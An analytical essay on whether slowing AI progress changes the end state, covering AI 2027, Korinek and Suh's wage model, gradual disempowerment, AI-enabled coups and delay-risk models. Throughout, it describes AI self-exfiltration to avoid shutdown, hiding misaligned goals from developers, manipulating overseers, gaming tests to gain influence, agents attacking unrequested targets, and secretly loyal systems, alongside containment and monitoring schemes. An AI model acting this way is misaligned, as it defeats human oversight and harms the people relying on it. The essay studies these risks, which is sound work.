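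Harms considers the race ending the only realistic one. He writes that the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles", several of them around the committee's vote to slow down. Agent-4 would probably have read *AI 2027*, so it would foresee the risk of a shutdown and copy itself out of its datacentre first. Harms expects political leaders, who are used to managing people, to ask for better oversight instead of a fundamentally different kind of AI. A country that stopped and returned to weaker models would soon fall behind its rival. If both countries paused, enthusiasts would take the models somewhere else. The safety work might also backfire, because developers who keep choosing systems that look safe will partly be selecting for the appearance of safety. Harms concludes that only a global moratorium seems likely to work, and that getting one would be extremely hard.

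He still thinks delay can be useful. He agrees with a view he attributes to Kokotajlo, that things are much more likely to go well if superintelligence arrives after 2030. If humanity reaches 2050 without a disaster or a handover to AI, he thinks it will probably be safe. He also believes that researchers are already doing useful alignment work on existing models, so more years of it would help, and he wants people to push hard for a slowdown. He doubts that a slowdown would hold if only the United States, or even the United States and China together, took part, but he doesn't claim that a ten-year delay would achieve nothing if the world managed one.

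Mechanize and MIRI disagree most sharply about whether a halt is possible. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, people at MIRI think the public is tired of cautious messages and might rise up if somebody explained the danger plainly. The view held by Mechanize's founders implies that any ban the public won would eventually collapse. In their reply to the book, copied with a reader's comments in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, they treat the book as the closest thing to a standard case for AI doom. Drago makes the title's complaint of unfalsifiability against Mechanize. It applies to some extent to both sides, because a forecast that is confident about the end but flexible about everything before it gives people very little to check in the meantime.

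### A model with a fast and a slow scenario

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Korinek and Suh model how automation affects wages and output. Two of their scenarios differ only in how long machines take to learn every task, so comparing them is a more precise way to ask whether speed changes where the economy ends up.

In the model, all work consists of small tasks that vary in complexity, which Korinek and Suh suggest measuring by the compute a machine needs for each one. People can do any task, but machines can do only those below a frontier of complexity that rises exponentially, much as computing power has. The tasks complement each other, so doing a lot of one doesn't make up for neglecting another.

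Automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, but lowers them by concentrating workers in fewer tasks. The productivity effect is larger at first but is later outweighed, so for a given amount of capital, wages rise and then fall.

A unit of labour earns only what a unit of capital earns once the share of tasks that machines can do reaches K/(K + L), where K is the amount of capital and L is the amount of labour. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, that threshold is ten elevenths of all tasks, so wages can collapse while some tasks still require people. Investment raises K and therefore the threshold, so wages depend on how fast automation advances relative to how fast capital grows.

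Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. They take the dates for the two AGI scenarios from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who estimated in 2023 that AGI could be 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | Automation | Wages | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and never all of them | Rise indefinitely | Grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up | Growth settles at 18% a year |
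| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years | Takes off earlier and settles at the same rate |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 | Keeps growing, with wages rising alongside it after the recovery |

The two AGI scenarios end in the same place. Their long-run growth rate is (A − ρ − δ)/η, where A is productivity, ρ is how impatient people are, δ is how quickly capital wears out and η is how reluctant people are to let their consumption change over time. In the paper, these are 0.5, 0.04, 0.1 and 2 respectively, which gives growth of 18% a year. The time taken to reach full automation isn't in the formula, and it doesn't affect the final wage either, which equals A. The paper's starting values imply an initial wage of about 1.4, so workers in both scenarios end up with roughly a third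 of what they earned at the beginning, though they have more good years first in the slow scenario.

This result depends on the assumption that the complexity of human tasks has an upper limit. Korinek and Suh defend that assumption by arguing that the human brain has finite computing power. If there is a limit, a rising automation frontier must eventually pass it, and wages must then fall to the return on capital no matter how much people save.

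If there is no limit, speed can determine the destination. Machines then never run out of tasks to learn, and what matters is the rate at which they take over the remaining ones. With the paper's values, the formulas give these results:

| Share of remaining tasks automated each year | Long-run growth in wages |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% a year |
| 5% | 10% a year |
| 9% | 18% a year |
| 15% | 6% a year |
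| 20% | None, after a collapse |

Faster automation helps workers up to a rate of 9%, because it lets the economy use its capital better. Beyond that, investment can't keep up, and above 18% workers lose their special value and never regain it. A permanent difference in pace therefore determines whether wages keep rising or stay at the bottom. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek accordingly identifies task complexity and the speed of AI progress as the two things that determine what happens to wages.

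Other changes to the model also alter the result. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages eventually fall to the return on capital even when tasks never run out. If machines also automate research, productivity growth accelerates, and wages can rise without limit after the collapse. Korinek and Suh think both effects are plausible, but their model doesn't combine them, so treating the wage collapse as a forecast would be rash.

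In the model, restricting automation prevents a collapse in wages only if the restriction is permanent. Korinek and Suh imagine a government that wants wages to grow as fast as possible. In the 20-year scenario, it leaves automation alone until year 14 and then holds it back. Wages grow exponentially, but the economy gives up a rising share of what it could have produced, eventually almost 100%. If the government ever lifted the restriction, machines would take over the remaining tasks and wages would fall as before, only later. A society might keep such a restriction without thinking of it as one, by insisting that priests, judges and lawmakers be human. Enough jobs like that could keep human labour scarce.

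Low wages wouldn't necessarily make people poor. The model has one representative household, which supplies all the labour and owns all the capital. When machines take over the work, that household loses most of its wage but becomes enormously rich from its investments. In reality, some people own a great deal of capital and many own almost none. Because the model leaves out this inequality, it can't show whether a slow transition would divide the gains differently from a fast one.

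### An urn that settles differently every time

Even if everyone ends up with the same technology, the details could depend on history. In the 1980s the economist W. Brian Arthur studied how small early events can determine which of several competing technologies wins. He explained this with an urn containing one red and one white ball. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour, then repeats this many times.

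If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one white, and the chance of drawing red again is two thirds. Early draws have a large effect, but after a thousand draws, another ball changes the proportions by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The share of red balls therefore settles in every run, but at a different level each time. One run might settle near 20% red and another near 70%. Before the first draw, every final share between 0% and 100% is equally likely.

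Technologies with increasing returns behave similarly. As more people use one, companies do more to improve it, make products for it and train workers on it, so the next buyer is more likely to choose it. In Arthur's model of competing technologies, this feedback is stronger than in the simple urn, and one technology, not necessarily the best, takes the whole market.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis criticised this work in the 1990s. They accepted the mathematics but doubted that inferior technologies win very often. The standard example was the QWERTY keyboard, which supposedly survived against August Dvorak's faster layout only because typists had already learned it. Liebowitz and Margolis found that the evidence for Dvorak's layout was poor. One influential study came from the US Navy, where Dvorak was serving, and a more careful test in 1956 found little advantage in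 retraining typists. They also argued that if a much better alternative exists and people know about it, somebody can make money by helping them switch, for example with discounts or guarantees. History may still influence which product people use, and people may regret a choice in hindsight, but mistakes they could have recognised and profitably corrected at the time should be rare.

The reply supports Mechanize's argument about capability. If fully automated firms are much more productive than firms with human workers, investors have a strong reason to correct an early commitment to the weaker technology. But the argument only works if someone gains from the correction and is able to make it. Nobody earns a profit by taking power away from a government or company that controls the only superintelligence, and nobody would be left to make a correction after human extinction.

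The urn example is compatible with both views. After a thousand draws, the urn always contains 1,002 balls, but their mixture is unpredictable. Similarly, AI could reach much the same abilities in every history but serve different people and purposes. *Human Agency at Stake*, a commentary on the debate over the Mechanize essay, describes a similar reply, in which technology follows strict causes but its outcomes still diverge.

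But path dependence alone doesn't show that going slower helps. Drawing the balls once an hour instead of once a second gives the same range of results. Speed matters only if it changes the chances of each draw, perhaps because people use the time between draws to see what is happening and intervene. Advocates of a slowdown have to show that it would change those chances, for example by letting defensive inventions arrive before dangerous ones.

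### Which features the argument reaches

The determinist argument is stronger for capability than for the other three features of an end state. Simultaneous invention and competition both suggest that a world that keeps working on AI will build very capable systems sooner or later, whoever is in charge. Drago's examples show that a society can leave a useful technology alone for centuries, but they give little reason to expect the same of several rich companies and two rival governments that all want the same thing.

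This view is weaker on whether humans will keep control. Mechanize's founders predict that machines will do the work, but that leaves open whether people will still be able to give them orders. Competition might push people to hand over decisions as well as tasks, and some writers fear that humans could gradually lose control as a result. Yudkowsky and Soares do make a prediction about control, but it also assumes that nobody will learn to align superintelligence during any delay. Harms thinks longer delays improve the odds, so that assumption is disputed even within MIRI.

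The argument has little bearing on how power is distributed. Two worlds could automate every job in the same year and still differ in whether one committee or a billion shareholders owned the machines. Human welfare would depend on who owned the machines and whether the machines obeyed, unless Yudkowsky and Soares are right and nobody survives in either world.

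## The view that slow progress also ends in loss of human control

Humans might lose control on a slow path too, without any AI seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues in detail that even if AI improves only in small steps and AIs don't plot against humans, there is a substantial risk that humanity permanently loses its influence over the economy, culture and government. The paper adds that this loss could plausibly end in extinction.

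Other writers fear AI that obeys orders perfectly, but only from a few people. This could also happen without a sudden leap in AI capabilities. Both arguments are a problem for advocates of delay, because a plan could postpone superintelligence for ten years and still leave most people with no say in their future.

### Why institutions serve people at present

Economies and governments do roughly what people want, partly because people vote, strike, boycott companies and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible reason may matter more, which is that these institutions can't work without people.

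A customer in a rich country can easily buy a coffee, although the farmers and shippers who supply it have never met her and needn't care about her. They supply it because she can pay, and she can pay mainly because she does useful work herself. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century. People therefore do most of the economy's work and, through their spending, decide most of what it produces.

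States need people to pay taxes, fight wars and carry out orders. Kulveit and colleagues, following the sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that this need helped push rulers towards more inclusive government. Even a dictator has to staff a secret police, and its officers can refuse to shoot. Countries that live on oil money, known as rentier states, are a partial test of the idea. Their governments depend less on taxpayers, so citizens take less part in politics and rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the rich.

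Culture depends on people because ideas have always needed human minds to spread. A harmful ideology can do terrible damage, but if it ruins the communities that adopt it, it eventually runs out of followers. This protection is weak, as the twentieth century showed, but it does limit the damage.

### What changes when machines replace people

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other ones. AI that can do almost any cognitive task would leave workers with no obvious tasks to move to. Besides the competitive pressure that Barnett and colleagues describe, firms would have a regulatory reason to adopt AI, because minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes mostly don't apply to it. The expectation of automation also speeds it up. A student who thinks AI will do a job by the time she graduates has less reason to train for it, and employers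 who then can't find trained people have more reason to buy AI.

Managers would give up decisions for similar reasons. A firm that waits for a person to approve every purchase is slower than one that doesn't, and if the difference is large enough it goes out of business.

In culture, AI could supply the stories, news, friendship and advice that people now get from each other. Kulveit and colleagues give a small, early example of an idea spreading with the help of machines. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted an unstable, occasionally hostile persona called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce Sydney-like behaviour in another company's model, Llama 3.1 405B. Sydney did little harm, but an ideology that spread this way could survive even if it was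 ruinous for people.

A government with AI workers and AI soldiers would no longer depend on its citizens' taxes or obedience. Better surveillance could let it stop protests before they began. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to draft and interpret laws that voters would struggle to understand.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich through shares, state payments or a basic income, but a growing part of the economy serves purposes unrelated to them. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures have little influence on the surrounding states. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. A person might then have unlimited cheap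 entertainment but be unable to afford necessities.

Only absolute disempowerment would come close to matching the race ending of *AI 2027* in every respect. Under relative disempowerment, people would lose control, as they do in that ending, but they would be alive and comfortable.

### Why one institution might not rescue another

If the economy stopped serving people, voters could ask the government to step in. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that profit from automation can also use the money to influence the government and the public, through lobbying and advertising. They cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades shaping both laws and public attitudes.

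The tobacco industry delayed regulation for decades, but governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and restricted their advertising, and smoking fell in many rich countries. The example is therefore also evidence that governments can regulate a powerful industry. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that those governments still needed healthy workers and taxpayers.

They also argue that rescuing one institution can weaken another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and gives the money to people who have lost their jobs. This replaces their lost income, but citizens who used to fund the state now live on its payments, which shifts economic influence from them to the government. If only some countries refused to automate, the strongest economies could be those where people had the least influence.

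Kulveit and colleagues give no probability for any of this, but they quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 put a 50% chance on humanity gradually ceding control to AGI in a way that leads to extinction. He thought this would most likely happen between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the decade after. His estimate is a personal judgement, and few of the steps behind it are backed by data. The historical evidence is also limited. Rentier states suggest that governments become less responsive when they need their citizens less, but no state has ever been able to do without people entirely.

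### Christiano's version from 2019

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano told two connected stories that anticipated much of this argument. The first starts from the fact that machine learning works best on goals people can measure quickly. To persuade Bob to vote for Alice, a campaign can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants is much harder, because no quick test shows whether the help was good.

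More powerful AI would widen this gap. Police forces would reduce reported crime and make people feel safe, at first by preventing crime but eventually by hiding it. Investors would own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers would manipulate them into thinking they had succeeded.

Christiano expects people to notice such problems and fix them for a while, until the system becomes too complicated for human reasoning. People really would be getting richer, so intelligent observers would disagree about whether anything was wrong, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that it was. Some countries might slow down, but they would quickly fall behind.

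In his second story, training accidentally produces AI systems that seek influence. Developers might not notice, because doing well on tests is a good way for these systems to gain influence. The systems make themselves useful for years, until a war, cyberattack or natural disaster causes many automated systems to fail at once and people can't recover control. If people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would warn them.

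Christiano presents these as the main problems if researchers fail to make AI systems try to do what people want. Kulveit and colleagues think society could drift away from human interests even if every system did what its user asked. Solving alignment during a slowdown would largely address Christiano's worry but not theirs.

Christiano thinks fast progress makes both problems worse, but says he would still be scared if people had several years to respond. In a very fast takeoff, he expects much the same problems to arise inside an AI laboratory before the technology has spread across the world.

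### Obedient AI with a few people in charge

Most people could also end up powerless even if alignment succeeds. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) study how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power. In their summary, they name leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt this, and warn that such a coup could happen in established democracies.

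A coup today needs soldiers to take part and civil servants to keep the government running afterwards, and any of them can refuse. AI could do their jobs without refusing. Plotters might also give AI systems secret loyalties, so that the systems appear to serve a company or government but work for someone else. Or senior officials might reserve for themselves the best systems for weapons, strategy, persuasion and hacking. Kulveit and colleagues also rely on the point that AI could replace soldiers and officials who might refuse, but in a coup somebody exploits this on purpose.

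The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* describes an attempt to prevent this. An Oversight Committee of ten to twenty people controls the AI. Company executives hold about half the seats, and government officials, including the president, hold the rest. The full committee must approve any change to the AI's written goals. Every member can read the others' conversations with the AI, which makes it difficult to plot in secret.

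These rules protect the members mainly from each other. Outsiders still have some influence in March 2028, when the committee gives both major parties equal access to the AI's campaign advice. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute this decision partly to idealism and partly to the threat of whistleblowers, since Congress, the courts and the public would react badly if the committee chose the next president. But the committee mostly avoids deciding whether AI should serve all humans or just Americans, and whether anyone should guard against the committee itself.

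The committee's members may never give up their power. If they wait until robots have replaced most workers and soldiers, the reactions they feared in 2028 will matter much less to them. A footnote compares them to the Conditioners in C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, a generation able to shape all later ones as it pleases.

A power grab isn't inevitable in this account. Kokotajlo and colleagues reason that if developers can align AI with a person, they can very likely align it with the law. Developers could train military AI to refuse to help with a coup, and to stay out of a constitutional crisis if the law is unclear. They could also share powerful systems widely, publish the principles on which AI gives advice, and have many people monitor the most dangerous uses. Davidson and colleagues recommend similar precautions, along with audits for secret loyalties and a rule that governments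 buy critical AI from several independent suppliers.

Going slower gives people time to adopt these precautions, but it may also increase the temptation to act first. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine an executive and a president who each think that the longer they wait, the more likely the other is to claim the AI's loyalty. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* treats pace and concentration as separate variables, so AI can progress gradually under one dominant developer or among many competitors.

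A coup by humans could also end with humans losing control. One reader of the LessWrong copy of *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and couldn't easily use other people to check on it. If the AI were misaligned, it could then take over.

### Plan A after most jobs have gone

Plan A would expose people to these dangers before superintelligence arrives. Even if everything went to plan, most people would lose their jobs and their bargaining power as workers about three years before that. Axios reports that the AI Futures Project wants more transparency from AI laboratories and power spread across more companies and countries. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, the plan is also supposed to keep the whole process reversible.

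Public research is a good defence against a coup by one company, because it makes a secret lead hard to keep and gives outside experts a better chance of finding hidden loyalties. This protection doesn't depend on people having jobs. But knowing how to train an AI gives ordinary people little power if they lack the compute to do it.

Spreading AI among many companies and countries also makes a coup harder, but it could make gradual disempowerment worse. Kulveit and colleagues blame competition for pushing people out of work and decision-making, and more competitors usually means more competition. Plan A's cap on economic growth would remove some of the pressure, since nobody could gain much by automating recklessly, but it wouldn't stop a firm from replacing its managers. A balance of power between governments might not protect citizens either, because each government could ignore its own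 citizens while keeping the others in check.

The citizens' dividend depends more on goodwill than the other answers do. It keeps people fed and gives businesses a reason to make things for them. But it also makes every government something like a rentier state, funded by permit sales instead of its citizens' work and able to threaten to stop their payments. Norway's example suggests that such a state can stay democratic, since Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, but it still needs its citizens to work and to serve in its army.

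Going back to an economy run by people would probably become more expensive every year. In 2031, voters who disliked what AI was doing could demand a return to the old economy at a tolerable cost. By 2038, the old economy would be a tiny part of the new one, and many people would have lost the skills to run it. Governments could still withdraw a faulty model or cancel a company's permit, but returning to the old economy would mean giving up most of everyone's income.

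Public research and the spread of power therefore look likely to continue once human labour is no longer needed, because rival companies and governments have their own reasons to defend them. The dividend and reversibility, however, depend on governments continuing to listen to citizens they no longer need. Plan A could prevent a global dictatorship and still leave most people dependent on their own governments for a generous income.

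### Aligned AI as a representative

This view may underestimate what aligned AI could do for people. If each citizen had an AI adviser as capable as those used by companies and ministries, people could understand complicated laws, negotiate and organise much better than now. Their advisers would also warn them about gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose developing AI delegates that represent people faithfully while keeping up with the competition.

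They doubt that this would be enough. A company whose AI stopped to consult people might lose business to one whose AI didn't. Many AI systems can also each do what their users want and together produce a result that nobody wants, just as drivers who all choose the fastest route can create a traffic jam.

The objection does weaken the argument, because people who can foresee a bad collective outcome and negotiate with each other in seconds have a good chance of avoiding it. Whether they avoided it would depend largely on whether everyone had an adviser that could help them do this, and whether those in power had to take any notice of its advice.

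Law-abiding AI might solve that problem too. A military system that refused illegal orders would replace the check once provided by soldiers who refused to shoot. But whoever designs the next version could remove that check. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that if an AI's written goals required it to obey the chief executive, he could order it to make its successor secretly loyal to him, and the order probably wouldn't be illegal.

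### Whether ownership and votes can outlast work

Many people already have influence without working. Pensioners don't staff factories or armies, but they own property and politicians compete for their votes. If people own the machines, as the household does in Korinek and Suh's model, perhaps they can keep their influence without doing the work.

Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's reply that owning capital doesn't preserve power when technology changes quickly. The English landed aristocracy entered the industrial revolution in a very strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. The example supports only the milder version of the argument, because many aristocrats stayed comfortable for generations after they stopped running the country. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Korinek and Stiglitz, who consider whether people might become too weak to defend their property.

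Pensioners keep their votes and property after they stop working because the law is enforced by police officers, judges and officials who have parents and pensions of their own. If AI took over enforcement, those rights would depend on how its developers had trained it and who could change that training. People could keep their property and votes after their labour was no longer needed, but only if they secured these rights while governments still needed their cooperation.

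### Whether people would notice in time

A slow process leaves time for people to object. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that writers on gradual disempowerment describe a society moving towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He says they include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. Besides Kulveit and colleagues, he criticises Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who expects smaller harms from AI to build up until a shock causes society to collapse.

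Jedlička points out that people react to what they believe is coming as well as to what has happened. A sound bank can fail if enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Fear of AI could likewise cause strikes, new political movements or violent conflict before the technology can replace most people. He calls such an upheaval a social singularity.

He is right that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes very little conflict, but less fair in suggesting that it overlooks resistance. The paper discusses regulation, taxes on AI and cultural opposition, and explains why competition might defeat them. Conflict also doesn't guarantee a better outcome. A revolt might end with a government that trusts its citizens less and automates its police sooner. Workers have the best chance of winning while a strike can still shut down the economy, so it matters a great deal how early they notice that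 they are losing power.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses a flowchart to show one route, in which capable AI comes into widespread use, and people lose their jobs and can't afford basic necessities. It concludes that much of the prevention would have to happen after AI was already in use, by managing its spread and making sure people's needs are met. The flowchart is based on an existing scenario of gradual disempowerment, so it organises the claim but doesn't test it.

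Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the process directly by tracking AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much popular culture it produces and how complicated new laws have become. Labour's share of GDP would be the easiest place to start, because it has been stable for so long that a large fall would stand out. But a fall would confirm only that AI was replacing workers, not that governments had stopped serving them.

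Under Plan A, labour's share of income would presumably collapse even if the plan succeeded, so it would be useless as a warning that humans were losing control. Governments and citizens would need to watch other signs, such as whether voters could still remove a government that wanted to stay in power, or whether courts still ruled against ministers and ministers obeyed.

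## The view that a slower path changes the outcome

Most advocates of a slowdown accept that somebody will eventually build superintelligence. They think taking longer gives the world a better chance of controlling it and sharing the power it brings. If so, delay could change three features of the end state and leave only capability the same.

Advocates disagree about how much time people need. The AI Futures Project wants about ten years. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for much less time in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thinks "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

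### A decade, or a year or two

Kokotajlo wants a decade mostly because of how safety research goes wrong. In an interview introduced by Rodriguez and Cox, he points out that some failures stay hidden until it is too late to fix them. A capable AI might realise that it has the wrong goals and hide them, so its developers can't simply test for the fault, correct it and test again.

He also expects interruptions. Researchers may change their basic methods more than once on the way to superintelligence, with many training runs for each method, and they will sometimes have to stop or start again with a different design. Each interruption might last only months, but the delays add up. Safety measures may also slow every step.

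Kokotajlo isn't sure that ten years would be enough, and he thinks it probably wouldn't be if only humans did the research. He hopes people would use the decade to build human-level AI researchers that really are aligned, and that a billion of them, thinking at 100 times human speed, could finish the research in a few years.

At first, nobody would know whether to trust these AI researchers. Scott Alexander describes the plan's precautions in his Astral Codex Ten post. Operators would keep the AIs in guarded datacentres, with connections so slow that copying one out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would monitor everything the AI researchers did. The AI researchers would first work on making AIs that people could trust with harder alignment problems. Alexander thinks these precautions could contain an AI as clever as the best humans but not a superintelligence, which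 is why the plan pauses for years at the lower level.

Amodei came to this view more recently. He thinks slowing down made little sense when people proposed it in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He changed his mind in 2026, partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development, at Anthropic and elsewhere. He was also persuaded by an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

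Researchers now have models worth studying. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei would use the extra time to run laboratories more carefully, improve alignment and testing, and advance interpretability, the science of what happens inside a model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a halt to training infeasible and undesirable, but he also rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares, whose lottery comparison treats the odds as more or less settled.

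### What people could do with the time

In an early analysis of takeoff speed for the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt and Ord set out most of the ways slower progress could help.

Safety researchers who work long before AGI exists have to guess what form it will take, and much of their work may turn out to be useless. In a slow takeoff, they could study systems that closely resemble the dangerous ones. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought this might make the researchers' work several times more valuable. Amodei made the same point in his remark about bacteria.

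A slow takeoff would probably also bring much more safety research. Once the danger looked close, public support for dealing with it might match or exceed support for work on climate change, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested that the total amount of work could become perhaps hundreds of times larger. That figure is a guess, and it assumes that worried people become useful researchers fairly quickly. If it is even roughly right, most of the safety work in a slow takeoff would come from people who are not yet working on the problem. A takeoff lasting weeks would be over before most of them had started.

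Governments also need time. If AIs do most of the alignment research, they might fit many years of it into a few months, but they can't speed up an election or a public debate in the same way. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that society would change much more slowly than technology because people would still think at their usual speed, even with AI assistants. If a company solved alignment in three months, the government would have had only those three months to prepare for superintelligence. Amodei wants extra time partly for public deliberation.

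A slower path could also give rivals time to catch up, which would spread power. Kokotajlo says it would be much better for the world if AI companies automated other people's jobs first and their own last. Instead they are starting with AI research, which helps the leader get further ahead. He expects that if dozens of companies offered equivalent systems, AI would become an ordinary commodity, and no single company would have an army of AIs with which to manipulate elections.

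Cotton-Barratt and Ord are less sure that a world with many powerful AI developers is better overall. Such a world would stay closer to the present balance of power, and one treacherous or faulty AI would be less likely to decide everything. But it would have more of the competition that Kulveit and colleagues blame for pushing people out of decision-making.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that people should push for a slow takeoff whenever they can influence it, but that safety researchers should mostly prepare for a fast one. Fewer people would get to work on the problem in a fast takeoff, so each would make more difference. These recommendations are consistent. A researcher can reasonably assume a fast takeoff when choosing a project, but a government shouldn't assume one when choosing a policy, because its policy affects the takeoff's speed.

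A reader of the forum copy of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's analysis asked whether its conclusions depend on how hard alignment is. They do to some extent, since extra work achieves little if the problem is trivial or hopeless. The reply was that any adjustment for difficulty should be modest, because no argument about the difficulty was strong enough to justify confidence either way.

### Which inventions come first

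Bostrom's completion conjecture is that people will eventually obtain all the important technologies, but he also argues that the order matters. Under his principle of differential technological development, people should try to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. For example, a reliable way to inspect an AI's goals is worth far more if it arrives before superintelligence than after.

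Toby Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) helps explain why order can matter more than overall speed. If everything happened a year earlier, people would get each new cure a year sooner. But if their own technology is eventually going to destroy them, that would also happen a year sooner, and they would gain nothing overall. Likewise, if a slowdown delayed every technology by ten years, including safety methods, events would follow in the same order, and the critic who says that a slowdown leads to the same outcome, only later, would be right. To change the outcome, a slowdown has to delay dangerous capabilities by more than it delays the means of controlling them.

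Concern about the order in which technologies arrive can also be a reason to hurry. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that it would be better to have superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology, because superintelligence could protect people from the dangers of nanotechnology but nanotechnology would offer little protection from superintelligence. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) extends this argument to other threats, such as those from synthetic biology. Delay tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all the other risks to humanity combined, and to raise it if the risk from AI is comparatively low.

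McAleese adds that the risk from AI could change during the wait. A war or a hardware overhang (a stock of computing power that developers could suddenly put to use) might increase it. Improvements in human intelligence might reduce it.

### Transition risk and background risk

These arguments are easier to compare using Bostrom's distinction between transition risk and background risk. People face a transition risk once, when they go through a change, and waiting doesn't add to it. An example is the risk of losing control when superintelligence first appears. Background risk builds up with every year spent in a given condition. A world with nuclear weapons faces some risk of nuclear war each year, so a longer wait for superintelligence means more years of that risk.

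A small model can combine the two. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. The chance of coming through safely after a delay of T years is:

S(T) = e^(−hT) × (1 − r₀e^(−kT))

Here h is the background risk per year, r₀ is the transition risk without any delay, and k is the rate at which extra time reduces that risk. The first factor is the chance of avoiding other catastrophes during the wait, and the factor in brackets is the chance of then surviving the arrival of superintelligence.

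Suppose r₀ is 0.5, h is 0.01 and k is 0.1. Building superintelligence now would then carry a 50% transition risk, other dangers would add about 1% a year, and each year of delay would remove roughly a tenth of the remaining transition risk.

| Delay | Transition risk left | Chance of coming through | Same, if time doesn't help (k = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 months | 48% | 51.5% | 49.8% |
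| 2 years | 41% | 58% | 49% |
| 10 years | 18% | 74% | 45% |
| 17 years | 9% | 77% | 42% |
| 50 years | Under 1% | 60% | 30% |

With these numbers, a ten-year delay raises the chance of success by 24 percentage points. The best delay is about 17 years. After that, safety research has removed most of the risk it can remove, and the other dangers keep accumulating.

Delay helps only if k is greater than h(1 − r₀)/r₀, which is 0.01 here. Waiting one more year at the start loses about h × (1 − r₀), or half a percentage point, because something else may go wrong in a world that would otherwise have been fine. It gains about k × r₀, or five percentage points. The gain is ten times the loss, so some delay would still be worthwhile even if k were much smaller than 0.1.

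Claiming that fast and slow scenarios converge on control means claiming that k is near zero. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to claiming this when they say that present methods lead to disaster whenever somebody uses them to build superintelligence.

Alexander describes the same trade-off informally in his Astral Codex Ten post. As AI is delayed, he writes, the risk from AI falls and the other risks rise until they are equal, and by then people have waited too long. That last claim is slightly too strict, because waiting is worthwhile until another year would add as much risk as it removes. In the example, the two risks become equal after nearly 14 years, but waiting another three years still lowers the total risk.

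A fixed background risk of 1% a year may be too low for a plan like Plan A. For much of the 2030s, AI would do most of the work, and people would be exposed to the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear. If this raised h to 0.03, a ten-year delay would give a 60% chance of coming through instead of 74%. But h could fall later. In Alexander's account, governments would let fully aligned AIs control the most dangerous weapons around 2040, before superintelligence. After that, he thinks waiting until 2100 would be fine if the AIs needed that long to be sure.

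*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) presents a formal model in which a laboratory remains exposed to hazards during a pause, though the exposure shrinks as the laboratory learns more about safety. If safety knowledge grows at a rate of m a month, a pause of δ months adds as much exposure as (1 − e^(−mδ))/m months at the original rate. With m at an invented value of 0.1, a year's pause adds about as much as seven months at that rate. Because m rises with the share of effort that the laboratory gives to safety, a pause protects people better if the laboratory uses it for safety research.

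### What four months can do

In the illustration, a four-month delay like the one in *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending raises the chance of success by one and a half percentage points. In the story, that delay makes the difference between human extinction and a flourishing world.

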